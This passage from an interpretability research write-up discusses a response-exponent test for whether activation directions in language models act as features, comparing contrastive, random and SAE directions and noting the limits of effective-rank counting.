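
The random differences are an especially good control because they come from real activations and the same arithmetic as the contrastive directions, but no concept separates the two sets. The higher exponent for contrastive directions is therefore evidence that the model responds differently to the concepts' directions. The higher exponent also appeared in five other models, but the effect is modest. At the median contrastive exponent of 2.30, an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a single direction does.

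SAE directions behaved much like random ones in the preliminary experiments but had an exponent above 2 here. The two results are compatible because the exponent adjusts for how sensitive the model is to each direction. An SAE direction may need a large push to have any effect, while a mixture of two SAE directions needs an even larger one.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used 33 contrasts, covering ten natural languages, nine programming languages, and 14 other distinctions such as gender, wealth, tense, sentiment and refusal. None concerned reasoning, and the closest was probably certainty. Many of the contrasts came from near-minimal pairs, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", which are hard to write for reasoning. We therefore can't assume that a difference of means between maths problems and trivia would pass the same test. Hong and colleagues' direction would be easy to test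 this way, with differences between random halves of the same questions as a control.

The test can't produce a complete list by itself. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest possible exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They suspect that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

Their result also shows a problem with counting directions by effective rank. A response with p = 2 depends on a matrix like M, which has at most one eigenvalue per dimension, so it can't single out more directions than the layer has dimensions. Even if a model stored tens of thousands of features in 2,304 dimensions and responded distinctively to each one, κ would be at most 2,304.
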